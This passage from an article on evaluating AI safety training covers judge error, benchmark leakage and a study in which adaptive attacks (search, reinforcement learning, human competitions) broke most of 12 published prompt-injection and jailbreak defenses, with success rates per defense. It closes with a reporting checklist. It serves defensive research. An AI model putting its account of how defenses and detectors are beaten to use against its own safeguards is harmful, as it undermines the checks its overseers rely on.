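Suppose s is 0.9 and f is 0.05. If the true rates are 6% and 24%, the measured rates are 10.1% and 25.4%, so the gap shrinks from 18 points to 15.3. If the judge catches only 60% of the harmful replies that an unfamiliar partner draws out, the second measured rate falls to 18.2% and the gap to 8.1 points. Comparing the judge with human labels only on training conversations would not reveal this lower detection rate.

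Public benchmarks can leak into training. Liu and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam on WildJailbreak, the source of its training seeds. Kwon and colleagues prepared their attacker partly with AdvBench, a list that many safety tests use. A benchmark can also leak indirectly, when a developer trains on text from a model that was trained on it. New requests that researchers keep private until the test are the safest choice, but they stop being new once published.

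### Fixed and adaptive attackers

Every column so far represents a fixed attacker, or one that adjusts only through what it reads in the conversation. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this overstates a defense's robustness by attacking 12 published defenses with methods tuned to each, including search, reinforcement learning and an online competition with more than 500 people. Most of the defenses had originally reported an ASR near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

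MetaSecAlign, which trains a model on prepared examples of prompt injection, had an attack success rate (ASR) of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks and 96% against an adaptive search. Circuit Breakers, another defense that trains on prepared attacks, failed 100% of the time on HarmBench. PIGuard, a filter that was one of the more resistant defenses, still let 71% of attacks through. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human competitors together succeeded every time.

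These numbers don't carry over directly to co-trained defenders, which face new attacks throughout training. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, only training that searches for new attacks as it runs gave meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it searched for. Of the 12 defenses, the closest to co-training is Data Sentinel, a detector trained with a *minimax* objective, meaning against the strongest injections its own training can produce. The adaptive attack got past it in every trial. This result is a reason for caution about co-training, though Data Sentinel only detects injections and doesn't have to act safely as an agent.

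The experiment assumes an attacker with plenty of compute, so it tests whether a defense can be broken, not how much effort that takes. The attacker's knowledge also matters. Against MELON, a defense that runs the model twice and compares the results, the attack success rate was 76% when the attacker didn't know the design and 95% when it did.

To add this test to the matrix, a researcher would freeze each defender and train a new attacker from every family against it, giving each attacker the same training budget. Melting Pot uses a similar method with *exploiters*, agents that train directly on a test scenario to estimate the best possible score. Exploiters sometimes scored below the agents they were meant to outperform, because learning from scratch against strong bots is hard. Similarly, a defender may withstand one adaptive attacker because that attacker was badly trained.

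### The minimum report

A study that claims its safety training transfers to new partner models would need to report at least the following:

1. **The partners.** The base model and known training sources of each test partner, and whether anyone used it for training, tuning or writing attacks. At least one family should be absent from all three.
2. **The whole matrix.** Every cell, with a row for the untrained model, plus the mean and the worst case for each defender.
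3. **The runs.** At least three training runs per defender and per attacker, with confidence intervals calculated over runs.
4. **Usefulness.** Benign compliance, or the share of tasks completed with cooperative partners, for the same defenders in the same scaffold.
5. **An adaptive attacker.** A new attacker trained against each frozen defender, with its compute, its number of attempts and its knowledge of the defense.
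6. **The judge.** The judge's error rates against human labels, measured separately for training partners and held-out ones.
7. **The setting.** The scaffold, chat template, communication topology and rule for counting a success, all the same in every cell.

The claim should then name the partners and how many attempts each one had, so that another team can check it. For example, a paper could report that "training removed half the failures against Llama and Gemma attackers given 1,000 attempts each" instead of calling the model "robust to unseen attackers."
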